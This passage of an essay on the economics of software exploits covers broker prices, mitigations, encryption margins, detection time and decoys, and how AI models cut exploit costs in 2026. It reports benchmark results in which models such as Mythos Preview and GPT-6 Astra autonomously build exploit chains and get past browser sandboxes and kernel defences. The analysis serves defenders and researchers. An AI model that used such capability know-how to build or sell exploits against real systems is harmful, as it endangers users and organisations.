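In the same announcement, Zerodium cut its price for an iPhone exploit that requires the victim to click on something, "in accordance with market trends". Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, note that prices can fall when sellers offer too many exploits of one kind. In their account, an exploit's price depends on its usefulness to the buyer, its scarcity, whether the sale is exclusive, its legal risks, and whether there is a cheaper way to reach the same goal. The cost of producing an exploit limits supply but doesn't set the price.

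The Russian broker Operation Zero raised its offer for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million and, as SecurityWeek reported, attributed the increase to "high demand on the market". The increase doesn't mean that phones had become a hundred times harder to break into. The fivefold gap between Chrome and Firefox in the table also doesn't simply reflect a difference in difficulty, since far more people use Chrome.

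*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) gives an even clearer example from the researcher Charlie Miller, who described in 2007 how he had sold a zero-day in Linux. One US agency offered $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. The offers differed this much even though the flaw and the work behind it were the same.

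According to the compilation, offers should also not be treated as sales, and brokers have historically paid an estimated 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum. The best-documented sale to Operation Zero was far below that range. Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor, received $1.3 million for eight exploits, an average of about $162,500. The comparison is loose because these may not have been complete phone exploits of the kind for which the company advertised $20 million. Williams had also stolen them from his employer, so his price may have had nothing to do with their development cost.

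A broker's advertised price is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what Schechter called the cost to break, because outsiders rarely know whether anyone has accepted the offer. Apple's rewards are easier to interpret because Apple fixes the vulnerabilities it buys. *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reported that Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million in October 2025, with bonuses that could more than double the payment.

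The lists suggest that breaking into an updated phone has become much more expensive since 2012, because so large an increase is hard to explain by demand alone, but they don't show how much more expensive. An exploit with a high valuation doesn't necessarily take months to build. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security firm XBOW took six days, with the help of AI, to build a Chrome exploit valued at $250,000.

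### Expensive exploits and secrecy

In a 2009 mailing-list message, *Re: Exploits matter*, the security researcher Dan Geer argued that the more an exploit costs its owner, the less likely the owner is to give it away. He therefore expected a growing share of exploitable vulnerabilities to stay in private hands as costs rise. A company that spent a year on an exploit will want its money back. Geer offered no figures, but the argument is plausible, and it adds to Dullien's worry that mitigations drive away the hobbyists who report bugs.

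According to Pesoli and colleagues, a 2017 study by the research institute RAND found that zero-day vulnerabilities can stay secret for years.

Secrecy also makes counts of zero-days hard to interpret. Google's threat analysts tracked 90 that attackers used in 2025. That is a small number compared with the tens of thousands of vulnerabilities published each year, but Google can count only the zero-days that somebody caught. If the total fell to 50 next year, we couldn't tell from the count alone whether attackers had given up because of the cost or, as Geer feared, had become more careful with exploits that were now harder to replace.

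Exploits don't always stay with the people who paid for them. ForkLog describes Coruna, a set of tools with 23 iPhone exploits that a US defence contractor probably wrote. It later reached a group in China that used it to steal from people's cryptocurrency wallets. Another set of iPhone exploits, DarkSword, appeared on a public code-sharing site in March 2026. Criminals who could never have paid the one-off cost got these exploits for little or nothing. Coruna worked only on iPhone software up to version 17.2.1, so people who had installed later versions were safe from it. The high price protected ordinary users until the exploits spread, and after that they depended on patches.

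### Whether states care about cost

*Mickens on Security* (Schneier on Security, 2015) quotes a well-known joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, which divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, and "not-Mossad". A good password and some caution with email will probably protect you from not-Mossad, but nothing will protect you from Mossad. If that is right, raising the attacker's cost is useless against the attackers people fear most.

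Even intelligence agencies have limited budgets for buying vulnerabilities. A leaked US budget for 2013 gave the National Security Agency $25.1 million to buy them covertly, which *Confirmed Historical Prices* estimates was enough for perhaps 100 to 600 at the prices of the time. The agency could also develop its own.

Governments that buy commercial spyware also pay per target. In 2016 a leaked price list from NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, showed a $500,000 installation fee plus $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones or Android phones, which comes to $115,000 per phone. A hundred additional targets cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. A government could easily pay $8,000 to monitor a journalist it considered dangerous, but monitoring a million people at that price would cost $8 billion.

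One reader of Schneier's blog made a similar point in reply to Mickens, writing that widespread encryption is meant to make surveillance expensive enough that agencies have to choose their targets. It can do this without protecting any particular target.

States also seem to consider price. TrendAI argues that exploits for firewalls and other equipment at the edge of a company's network are cheap for the access they give, and that "cost-conscious state actors" favour them for this reason. An agency can afford to lose a $100,000 exploit more easily than one worth $7 million. Business technology makes up a large share of Google's zero-day count, which is consistent with this argument, but price may not be the only reason, since a firewall is also a convenient way into the network behind it. TrendAI sells security products and has an interest in the subject, but its comparison uses price lists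 that anyone can check.

So Mickens is roughly right about someone a rich state has already decided to pursue at almost any cost, but he is wrong if his joke means that states ignore cost when deciding whom to pursue and how.

### Moving to a cheaper route

If some attacks become expensive, attackers should turn to others, and break-ins do begin in several different ways. Pesoli and colleagues quote two large annual reports from 2025, by the telecommunications company Verizon and the security firm Mandiant:

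| How the break-in began | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 20% | 33% |
| Stolen credentials, such as passwords | 22% | 16% |
| Phishing (deceptive messages) | 16% | 14% |

Mandiant's figures cover only the cases it investigated in which it could identify how the attacker got in. Its clients are organisations that called for expert help after an attack, which may be why exploits are more common in its data than in Verizon's.

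In both reports, stolen credentials and phishing together account for about a third or more of break-ins. Attackers who used them didn't need a new exploit, and many who did exploit a vulnerability used one that was already public. A company that spent its whole budget on stopping zero-days would leave most of these routes open. But one year's shares can't show that attackers switched routes because one became harder to use. Comparing break-ins before and after a large change in defences can help show this.

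British banks replaced magnetic-stripe cards with cards that also had a chip, which was much harder to copy. Criminals kept cloning the stripe, but used the copies at cash machines abroad that did not check for a chip. Fraud also moved to telephone and internet purchases, where the shop never sees the card. The banks had expected some of this, but their losses rose much higher than they had forecast. Many then gave customers small card readers that checked the PIN for online transactions too.

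The chip worked as intended, and criminals moved to kinds of fraud that it didn't cover. Displacement doesn't account for all of the increase, because online shopping was growing at the same time and would have attracted more fraud anyway. Allodi and colleagues note that criminals who attack chip cards update their small set of methods quickly, unlike the attackers in the Symantec data, so work-averse attackers can evidently move fast when an old method stops making money.

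In OODA Loop's *The (Dis)illusion of Control*, former US intelligence officer Michael Tanji argues that a single organisation has very little influence over an attacker's costs. It has no meaningful control over the hardware, operating systems, applications and network protocols it depends on, and any of them may contain the flaw that lets an attacker in. He thinks "raise the attacker's cost" usually turns into advice to spend more on products that have already failed. He would rather companies watched their own computers closely, exposed less to the internet, and made recovery so cheap that a break-in hardly mattered.

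Tanji is right about the cost of developing an exploit. Apple can make an iPhone exploit more expensive, but a company that buys iPhones for its staff can't. The company has some control over stolen passwords and phishing, and over how soon it installs patches. In Garrity's data for early 2026, 23% of newly exploited vulnerabilities had been attacked by the day they were published, when a customer could do little about them. But the first evidence of exploitation came a median of 80 days after publication, so for about half of these vulnerabilities, a company that installed an available patch within two months of publication would have done so before anyone reported an attack.

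## Why some defences stay expensive to break and others do not

Two defences that take equal effort to build can differ greatly in how much they cost an attacker to beat. That difference also changes over time, because attackers' tools improve while most defences stay the same. To compare defences, we need to know how much each one raises the attacker's cost for a given amount of the defender's effort, and how long the increase lasts.

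Of the available defences, encryption creates the most work for the attacker relative to the effort it takes from the defender. A key of *b* binary digits, or bits, has 2<sup>*b*</sup> possible values, and an attacker who guesses will on average have to try about half of them to find the right one. Each extra bit doubles that work, while the defender only has to store and use a slightly longer key.

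DES, a cipher introduced in 1977, has 56-bit keys. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2001) reports that a machine built in 1998 for $130,000 could find a DES key in 112 hours. The same machine would need about 13 years to find a key ten bits longer, and about 60 billion billion years to find a 128-bit key.

The doubling holds only if trying every key is the best attack. RSA, a cipher whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number, needs far longer keys because factoring methods are much faster than trying every key. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists NIST minimums of 112 bits for ciphers like DES and 2,048 bits for RSA, which should be adequate until 2030.

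Lenstra and Verheul also describe some networks that let users choose a 14-character password but encrypted its two halves separately, which lost the advantage of the extra length. If the characters are letters and digits, there are about 10<sup>25</sup> such passwords, but an attacker who can check each half on its own needs at most seven trillion guesses. Obstacles multiply the attacker's work only if the attacker has to get past all of them at once. Otherwise, the work for each one is just added together.

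*Friction*, a defence that makes an attack tedious but still possible with enough work, usually adds to the attacker's cost rather than multiplying it. If an exploit costs $100,000 to develop, a mitigation that adds $100,000 of tedious work doubles the attacker's cost. A second mitigation of the same size raises the total by only 50%, and a third raises it by 33%. To match ten extra key bits, the defender would need 1,023 of these mitigations and would have to maintain them all. Some friction does multiply the attacker's cost, for example by making every step take three times as long, but it does so only once.

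A *hard barrier* blocks a whole kind of attack unless the attacker finds a separate flaw. A browser sandbox is one example, and getting past it costs as much as a flaw in the sandbox. The defender can raise that price by keeping the barrier small and testing it thoroughly. But a barrier also depends on the systems it runs on. Böhme (2025), in *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*, gives the example of a 2023 flaw in some AMD processors that leaked data across sandbox boundaries, no matter how well programmers had written the sandboxes.

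Some mitigations are hard to classify. Many systems place a program's code and data at unpredictable positions in memory, so an exploit can't rely on knowing where they are. This is friction for an attacker who can keep guessing, but it is close to a hard barrier for one who gets a single try.

### Measuring mitigations against AI models

*ExploitGym* (2026), a test of whether AI models can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits, is a rare measurement of how well mitigations work. The researchers gave seven models 898 vulnerabilities with the main mitigations switched off, then repeated each successful attempt with those mitigations on.

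| Model | Successes with mitigations off | Successes with mitigations on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Four weaker models combined | 38 | 0 |

The same mitigations stopped all of the weaker models' exploits but only 71% of Mythos Preview's, so the protection they give depends heavily on the attacker. These figures probably overstate the effect somewhat, because the researchers repeated only the successful attempts, and a model that succeeded once might have failed the second time even without the mitigations. Each attempt also had a two-hour limit, and Mythos Preview kept finding more exploits when it had longer.

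Anthropic warned in 2026 that AI particularly weakens defences that rely on friction, but hard barriers did not clearly do better in this test. Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, even though the researchers had switched on the engine's internal sandbox. It kept only 25 of 107 for ordinary programs, which had no such sandbox. The vulnerabilities were different, so these results don't fairly compare the two kinds of defence, but we evidently can't tell how difficult a defence is to break just because it is called a hard barrier.

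The same sandbox shows that a barrier can stop working suddenly, with little warning for a defender who had tested it against every earlier model. In another test, reported in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Mythos Preview took full control of Chrome's engine for 21 of the 41 flaws tested. No other model did this for any of the flaws under the same conditions, and the best result with specially built supporting software was two.

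### How long a margin lasts

Suppose an attack costs *M* times as much as it is worth to the attacker, and the attacker's cost of work halves every *h* months. The attack becomes worthwhile after

*t = h·log<sub>2</sub>(M)* months

because log<sub>2</sub>(*M*) is the number of halvings needed to use up the margin. A 1,000-fold margin takes about ten halvings.

| Starting margin | *h* = 18 months | *h* = 6 months | *h* = 2 months |
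|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 18 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 10-fold | 60 months | 20 months | 7 months |
| 1,000-fold | 179 months | 60 months | 20 months |
| 1,000,000-fold | 359 months | 120 months | 40 months |

Doubling the attacker's cost adds only *h* months of protection. If *h* = 6, the mitigation that raised the cost of an exploit from $100,000 to $200,000 would therefore add six months, which may be less time than the mitigation took to build. Ten extra key bits give a 1,024-fold margin, which lasts about as long as the 1,000-fold margin in the table.

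The value of *h* also differs between defences. Exploits take skilled work, which AI can quickly make cheaper. Trying every key takes little skill but an enormous amount of computing, so cheaper expertise hardly helps the attacker unless it leads to a better method. This is another reason long keys stay expensive to break.

For decades, designers have planned for cheaper computing by deciding how long a secret has to last and adding enough bits to the key in advance. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every 18 months and that attackers' budgets would double every ten years. Together these would increase an attacker's computing power about 200 times each decade, which takes just under eight extra bits to offset. They also assumed that DES, with its 56-bit key, was good enough for business in 1982. On these assumptions, the same protection would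 need about 79 bits by 2012, and a 128-bit key would be adequate until the mid-2070s.

Lenstra and Verheul assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, and checked this against past designs for machines that search for DES keys. A 1980 design would have cost $50 million and taken two days to find a key, so a $1 million machine would have needed about 100 days. By 1993, the doubling should have cut that to six hours. A detailed $1 million design from that year needed 3.5 hours, fairly close to the prediction. The machine actually built in 1998 was about 24 times slower than the trend predicted for its price, apparently because small machines are inefficient.

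Such trends don't allow for what Lenstra and Verheul call "a single bright idea". In the 1980s a new type of attack broke knapsack systems, a popular family of ciphers. Large enough quantum computers would break RSA and every other public-key system Lenstra and Verheul considered, but their calculations leave this possibility out. Sudden breaks like these don't fit the durability formula, which assumes that the attacker's costs fall smoothly and the value of the prize stays the same.

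They also found that badly designed systems or weak passwords, not short keys, caused nearly all failures, which supports Blaze's warning against relying on a cipher's work factor.

### Whether economic mitigations only buy time

The main criticism of purely economic mitigations is that they become less effective as attackers develop new techniques. Somebody works out a general way past the mitigation, others copy it, and what once took an expert several weeks becomes a routine step. Dullien's point that attackers can reuse a method for getting past a mitigation is a version of this argument. Meanwhile, the defender still has to live with the mitigation's drawbacks, often slower programs and more complicated code.

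Böhme argues that defences are useful even though attackers will always find another way in. He describes a phone maker whose customers keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways to remove the phone's restrictions. For two decades the company answers each jailbreak with a patch or a new mitigation, and the work needed for the next one grows until it is impractical. A level of access that used to be enough for a jailbreak is now only the start of "a year-long journey". Böhme gives no costs, but his account fits the rise in brokers' offers for phone exploits since 2012.

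In his example, the company keeps adding mitigations and makes some of them general enough to stop many attacks at once. After every successful attack, he recommends asking why the existing defences missed it, then strengthening them against the most general form of that attack. This is a good answer to the criticism if defenders can do it faster than attackers learn. A single mitigation that its maker never improves will probably become less effective, as the critics say.

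Mitigations also reduce the number of attackers who can succeed. In *ExploitGym*, all seven models could exploit something with the mitigations off, but only three could with them on. How long this benefit lasts depends on how quickly the best attackers' abilities spread. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. That is a short time, but long enough to install many patches.

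Some new tools aim only to cover the period before a patch. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) describes Shirudo, free software that uses AI-written shields to block exploits on Linux systems without shutting them down. Such a shield can be useful even if attackers could eventually get round it, provided the patch arrives first. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports that Dick O'Brien of Symantec goes further. He thinks organisations should assume that attackers will exploit their systems and prepare for it, because the time available for patching is shrinking so fast.

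### Time to detect and respond

If a defence only buys time, how much time is enough? The security writer Winn Schwartau proposed a rule, which Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, set out for defenders and security companies:

*P > D + R*

A defence works when *P* > *D* + *R*, where *P* is how long the protection holds, *D* is how long it takes to detect the attack, and *R* is how long it takes to respond. Peer to Peer (2025), a legal technology magazine, gives the example of a bank whose alarm takes two minutes to alert the police. The police need another five minutes to arrive, so the vault has to hold for more than seven minutes.

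Schwartau doubts that anyone can measure *P* for a computer network, so he advises setting it to zero. This assumes an attacker can act freely in the system for *D + R*, which he calls the exposure. A jeweller's window offers no protection against a hammer, but if the alarm goes off within a second and the police take two minutes, the thieves have 121 seconds to grab what they can. In his network example, detection takes ten seconds, alerting somebody takes two minutes, getting that person to where they can act takes five, and fixing the problem takes two. The exposure is 9 minutes 10 seconds, and the company has to work out how much damage it could suffer in that time.

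The rule has a large advantage over relying on friction alone. When attackers get faster, the defender can't stop *P* from shrinking but can still shorten *D* and *R*.

Where detection happens also matters. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on protecting buildings, counts an intruder's delay only from the first point of detection. Suppose a fence takes five minutes to cut, a door takes three to force, and the guards need six to arrive. If the fence has a sensor, the guards arrive two minutes before the intruder gets through the door. If only the door has a sensor, the time spent cutting the fence doesn't help the guards, and they arrive three minutes too late.

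Defenders have often failed the test badly in real breaches. *When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) examined a public database of security incidents and found 150 cases of hacking or malicious software with an exact discovery time. Discovery took 198 days on average. About a third of the victims discovered the attack within 60 days, while one took six years. Only five cases also gave an exact time for the theft of data, ranging from two days to two months. In the four where the two times can be compared, the attackers had the data before anyone noticed the attack.

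Four cases is a very small sample. The database also contains only publicly disclosed breaches, so it probably misses attacks that defenders stopped early, which are the ones where the rule held. Still, the averages suggest that many organisations could gain more by noticing attacks sooner than by making them slightly harder.

Automated attackers leave defenders less time to respond. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the investment firm a16z, cites findings by the security company GreyNoise about a campaign in which AI agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Schwartau's example network would still have been responding nine minutes later. Breaking in is usually only the first step in a theft, so a nine-minute response might still have prevented some of the damage, but no human could have responded fast enough to prevent the break-ins.

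### The cost of burning an exploit

If a defender notices an exploit and the software maker patches the flaw, the attacker has *burned* the exploit and needs another one. If a replacement costs $700,000 and each use has a 1% chance of burning the exploit, every use costs the attacker $7,000 on average. The risk of detection thus turns a one-off cost into something close to a per-target cost, which protects ordinary people much better. But if a replacement costs only $20,000, the average cost per use falls to $200.

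Schechter and Smith's thief had only to decide how often to use an exploit. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, consider an owner, such as a state, that can also wait for a better occasion. They define an exploit's *stealth*, *s*, as the chance that it still works in the next period if its owner uses it now, and its *persistence*, *k*, as the chance that it still works if the owner doesn't. The owner uses it only when the stakes reach some threshold. The exploit is then worth

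*V = u·g / (1 − w·k + u·w·(k − s))*

where *u* is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, *g* is the average gain when they do, and *w* is the present value of a dollar received one period later.

In one of their examples, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, *w* is 0.9 and persistence is 0.8. If stealth is also 0.8, using the exploit adds no risk of losing it, so the owner should use it every year, and the exploit is worth 12.5. If better detection lowers stealth to 0.4, the owner should wait for stakes of 3 or higher, and the exploit's value drops to about 5.8. If stealth is 0.1, the value is about 4.3. Detection therefore lowers the exploit's value and gives its owner a reason to save it for important targets, as Mozilla's policy assumed.

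A defender who finds and fixes flaws quickly lowers the persistence of stored exploits, which makes each one worth less but also gives its owner a reason to use it before it expires. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that other people independently rediscovered only 3% to 5% of the vulnerabilities found in Chrome and Firefox over three years, which made waiting fairly safe. AI models can now find hundreds of flaws for a single release, so persistence is probably lower than it was then.

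Waiting is most worthwhile when a few occasions matter far more than the rest, as in international conflict. A criminal who steals card numbers gains about the same every time, so Axelrod and Iliev conclude that the criminal should use an exploit immediately and for as long as it works. This agrees with the Symantec data, in which Allodi and colleagues found that exploits stayed in use for a long time. The model also fits Stuxnet, the program that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Its designers had hidden it well, and somebody might have patched any of the four zero-days it relied on, so the model favours using it early. However, Axelrod and Iliev chose the example after the event and had to guess at its stealth and persistence.

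The risk of losing an exploit by using it deters attackers less when replacements are easy to make. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model built eight working exploits from them on its own. These exploits work only against people who haven't installed the patches, so they can't replace a zero-day against a careful target. But a criminal willing to settle for robbing people who update slowly could lose one exploit and move on to the next.

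### Decoys and the attacker's wasted effort

Defenders can also make attackers waste effort. A *honeypot* is a decoy computer with no legitimate users, so anyone who connects to it is probably an intruder. In *Make the Adversary Spend More*, Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026) propose judging decoys by a *deception exchange rate*, the attacker's wasted effort divided by the defender's cost. They estimate effort from the time an attacker spends in the decoy, the number of commands and return visits, and the complexity of any files the attacker uploads. The defender's cost includes computing, staff time and the risk of running the decoy. The weights in the ratio are a matter of judgment, so it can rank designs but can't show how many dollars an attacker lost.

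One proposed design would recognise returning attackers and show them the same fake computer, with their own files still on it. Ordinary software would keep the record, and a language model would be used only to write convincing replies to unusual commands.

So far the researchers have measured only the defender's side. They cut the text their model had to process in a session by 63%, from about 13,100 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to 4,900. This would raise the exchange rate about 2.7 times if those tokens were the defender's only cost and attackers still wasted as much effort as before. The researchers have not yet tested the second condition. One model passed their automatic checks for plausible replies about 97% of the time on its own, but only 57% of the time in the working decoy, partly because it printed its reasoning on the screen. They fixed the printing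 problem, but any implausible reply still matters because an attacker who sees through a decoy can leave at once, having wasted almost no effort.

They also concede that no decoy can make an attack too expensive for someone who values the target almost without limit. It can only delay such an attacker and gather information. Wasting an AI agent's time may not cost its owner much. In *ExploitGym*, an average attempt by GPT-5.5 took 70 minutes and cost about $35, so an hour in a decoy would cost the owner of a similar agent about $30.

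## How AI changed the cost of attacks and of defence

An hour of GPT-5.5's work in *ExploitGym* cost about $30, while Pesoli and colleagues put an hour of a security expert's time at $100 to $250. Hourly rates alone don't measure how much cheaper attacks have become, because a model may finish in hours what takes an expert weeks, but most of its attempts fail and its owner pays for those too. The cost of an exploit is the cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. During 2026 the success rate changed greatly, while the cost of an attempt changed rather little.

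### Mythos Preview in April 2026

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it first gave only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes about a thousand runs in which the model looked for vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash OpenBSD machines over the network, but not take them over.

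The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which of the thousand runs to pay for. Anyone who wanted a flaw that serious had to be prepared to pay for the whole search. The cost per finding was lower for someone who would accept any of them. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, Pesoli and colleagues calculate that each finding cost at most $417 to $833, not counting the work of determining which ones mattered.

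Earlier models could already find flaws fairly well. The larger change was in turning those flaws into exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, made working exploits from flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it 181 times. The attempts with Opus 4.6 cost about $4,000, or $2,000 per exploit. Even if the attempts with Mythos Preview had cost ten times as much in total, each exploit would have cost about $220.

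But nobody could have used these exploits to take over an ordinary Firefox user's computer. Mozilla had already patched the flaws, and the test program lacked the browser's sandbox and several other defences.

The results were more mixed against complete systems. Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, several thousand times. It found flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network but could not turn any of them into a working remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues attribute this failure to the kernel's layered defences. Mythos Preview did better at attacks that start from an ordinary account on the machine, and in nearly a dozen cases it combined two to four vulnerabilities to gain full control. It also found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw that gave complete control of some FreeBSD servers from anywhere on the internet. It did this in several hours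 without human help, but the usual mitigations happened not to protect the vulnerable code.

Exploiting known flaws cost even less. The model picked 40 flaws that looked promising from a list of 100 in Linux and wrote working exploits for more than half of those 40. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. A skilled researcher would traditionally have needed days or weeks for each.

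Attackers' reduced need for expertise may matter more than the money they save. Much of the one-off work of writing an exploit used to be learning, which Dullien put at one to four months for a modern browser. But Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for a remote exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues warn that AI weakens friction in particular, because a model running at scale gets through tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers to remain important.

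The Linux results support this only partly. The kernel's defences kept the model out over the network, but on the machine it got past several barriers by finding an additional vulnerability for each. An attacker may not be able to wear a barrier down, but can now search for a way round it at much lower cost.

Mozilla's records provide better evidence for hard barriers. Pesoli and colleagues report that Firefox engineers read logs of an AI model's failed attempts and saw it repeatedly try one kind of escape, which an earlier design change had blocked. Retrying didn't help because the route was gone. Against an attacker that isn't deterred by tedium, a barrier like this is more useful than one that only makes attacks tedious, provided its designers got it right.

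### Two benchmarks for exploits

Anthropic chose which of its own results to publish, so tests designed by outside researchers are a useful check. Two appeared in May 2026.

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw a model received a short description, the patch and a working copy of V8 with its normal defences switched on. It then had 300 turns, each consisting of some thinking and one action. Rather than recording only success or failure, the benchmark checks for 16 abilities in five tiers:

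1. running the flawed code
2. triggering the flaw
3. gaining limited control inside V8's own sandbox
4. reaching memory outside that sandbox
5. taking control of the whole engine.

A program does the checking, using random values that change each time, so a model can't pass by merely saying that it succeeded.

The eight publicly available models almost always reached the flawed code, and several gained some control inside the sandbox, but hardly any escaped it. Mythos Preview took control of the engine with 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 did so with one, and only when it ran in OpenAI's own software. Cheng and colleagues gave a total of 21 for Mythos Preview because they also counted a second version of the test, in which the software sometimes prompted the model to keep going or wrap up.

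An average attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204. It made three attempts at each flaw, so the main test cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws against its current version of V8. The reward is some indication of what Google thought the same work was worth when people did it, though it doesn't measure the labour involved.

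*ExploitGym* covers more ground. Its 898 vulnerabilities include 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to retrieve a secret that it can't read without breaking in. Multiplying the average cost of an attempt by 898, and dividing by the number of successes, gives the cost of an exploit with the main mitigations switched off:

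| Model | Cost per attempt | Working exploits | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $22 | 15 | $1,303 |
| GPT-5.4 | $25 | 54 | $423 |
| GPT-5.5 | $35 | 120 | $259 |

GPT-5.5 cost about a third more per attempt than GPT-5.4 but nearly 40% less per successful exploit, because many more of its attempts worked.

By the same arithmetic, the mitigations multiplied the cost of each exploit by 18 for GPT-5.4, just under 6 for GPT-5.5 and about 3.5 for Mythos Preview. These are rough estimates based on how many exploits still worked with the mitigations switched on. The figure for GPT-5.4 is imprecise because it rests on only three successes.

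The official scores also leave out some successful break-ins. Mythos Preview got the secret 226 times, but 69 of those didn't count because it used a different flaw from the one it had been given. For GPT-5.5, 90 out of 210 didn't count for the same reason. This rule is sensible for comparing models, but an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

### How quickly the spring results aged

Mythos Preview's lead did not last long. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched it on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. Sol found flaws in Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and Firefox, but did not build a complete exploit chain for either.

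In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 100%. The company was concerned that the model might have met some of the answers in its training data. It therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces the scores, which OpenAI measured without the safeguards that ordinary users face:

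| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| The 20 newer V8 flaws | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |

The second row is the most informative. Both models did far worse on the newer flaws, either because they had memorised something about the old ones or because the new ones are harder to exploit. Astra still scored more than three times what Sol did, and it found and used two zero-days in V8 in the process.

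Experts also tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra built a complete chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary account full control of the operating system. OpenAI gave the model its first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, which means it can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

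Mythos Preview failed to break into Linux remotely in April, but it would be unwise to assume that newer models will fail too. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported that a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, had found more than 400 vulnerabilities in a popular operating system's kernel that could give an attacker extra privileges.

### What happens after a flaw is found

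A thousand cheap bug reports are not worth much if nobody knows which are real. Pesoli and colleagues use the name *bugonomics* for the study of how AI changes the costs and value of security work, and they divide the cost of a campaign to find and fix vulnerabilities into five parts:

*C*<sub>total</sub> = *C*<sub>find</sub> + *C*<sub>validate</sub> + *C*<sub>impact</sub> + *C*<sub>package</sub> + *C*<sub>ship</sub>

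The first is the cost of generating candidate reports, including the failed runs. Someone then has to reproduce each report and discard duplicates and mistakes, and may also have to prove that an attacker could do real damage with the flaw. Packaging means preparing a patch with tests and an explanation. Finally, the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to review the change and release it.

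In an early campaign on Firefox, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to send Mozilla 112 reports, 22 of which turned out to be vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 were genuine, but not every genuine bug is a security problem. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert needs between half an hour and two hours to check a report. At the hourly rates they use, checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability.

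Suppose the model cost $10,000 to run and each report took one hour to check at $150. The total would be $26,800, or about $1,220 per vulnerability. If the model were free, the cost per vulnerability would fall only to about $760. Neither figure includes the cost of fixing the vulnerabilities. A cheaper model that produced more false alarms could raise the total.

Better models also reduce the checking needed. By May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated as high or critical in open-source software. About 91% were real, and 62% deserved one of those two ratings. Reviewers therefore checked 1.6 reports for each serious vulnerability, compared with eight in the Firefox campaign. The comparison favours the newer model because Firefox had been through years of expert scrutiny and most open-source projects have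 not, but at least some of the improvement is probably real.

Attackers pay for different work than defenders. They need an exploit that works reliably on the target's version of the software, gets past every barrier in the way and preferably goes unnoticed, but they don't have to package a patch or persuade a maintainer. Pesoli and colleagues argue that such exploit chains will remain a separate and more expensive product than bug reports. If finding the flaws accounts for $200,000 of a $700,000 exploit, making that step ten times cheaper only cuts the total to $520,000.

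The accounting is sound, but AI has since made the other steps cheaper too. Astra built whole exploit chains. Mythos Preview had already shown some skill at making exploits reliable. Cheng and colleagues describe a V8 flaw for which the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while the model's worked almost every time. Brokers were still offering millions of dollars for phone exploits in 2026, but their advertised prices would probably be slow to reflect a fall in production costs.

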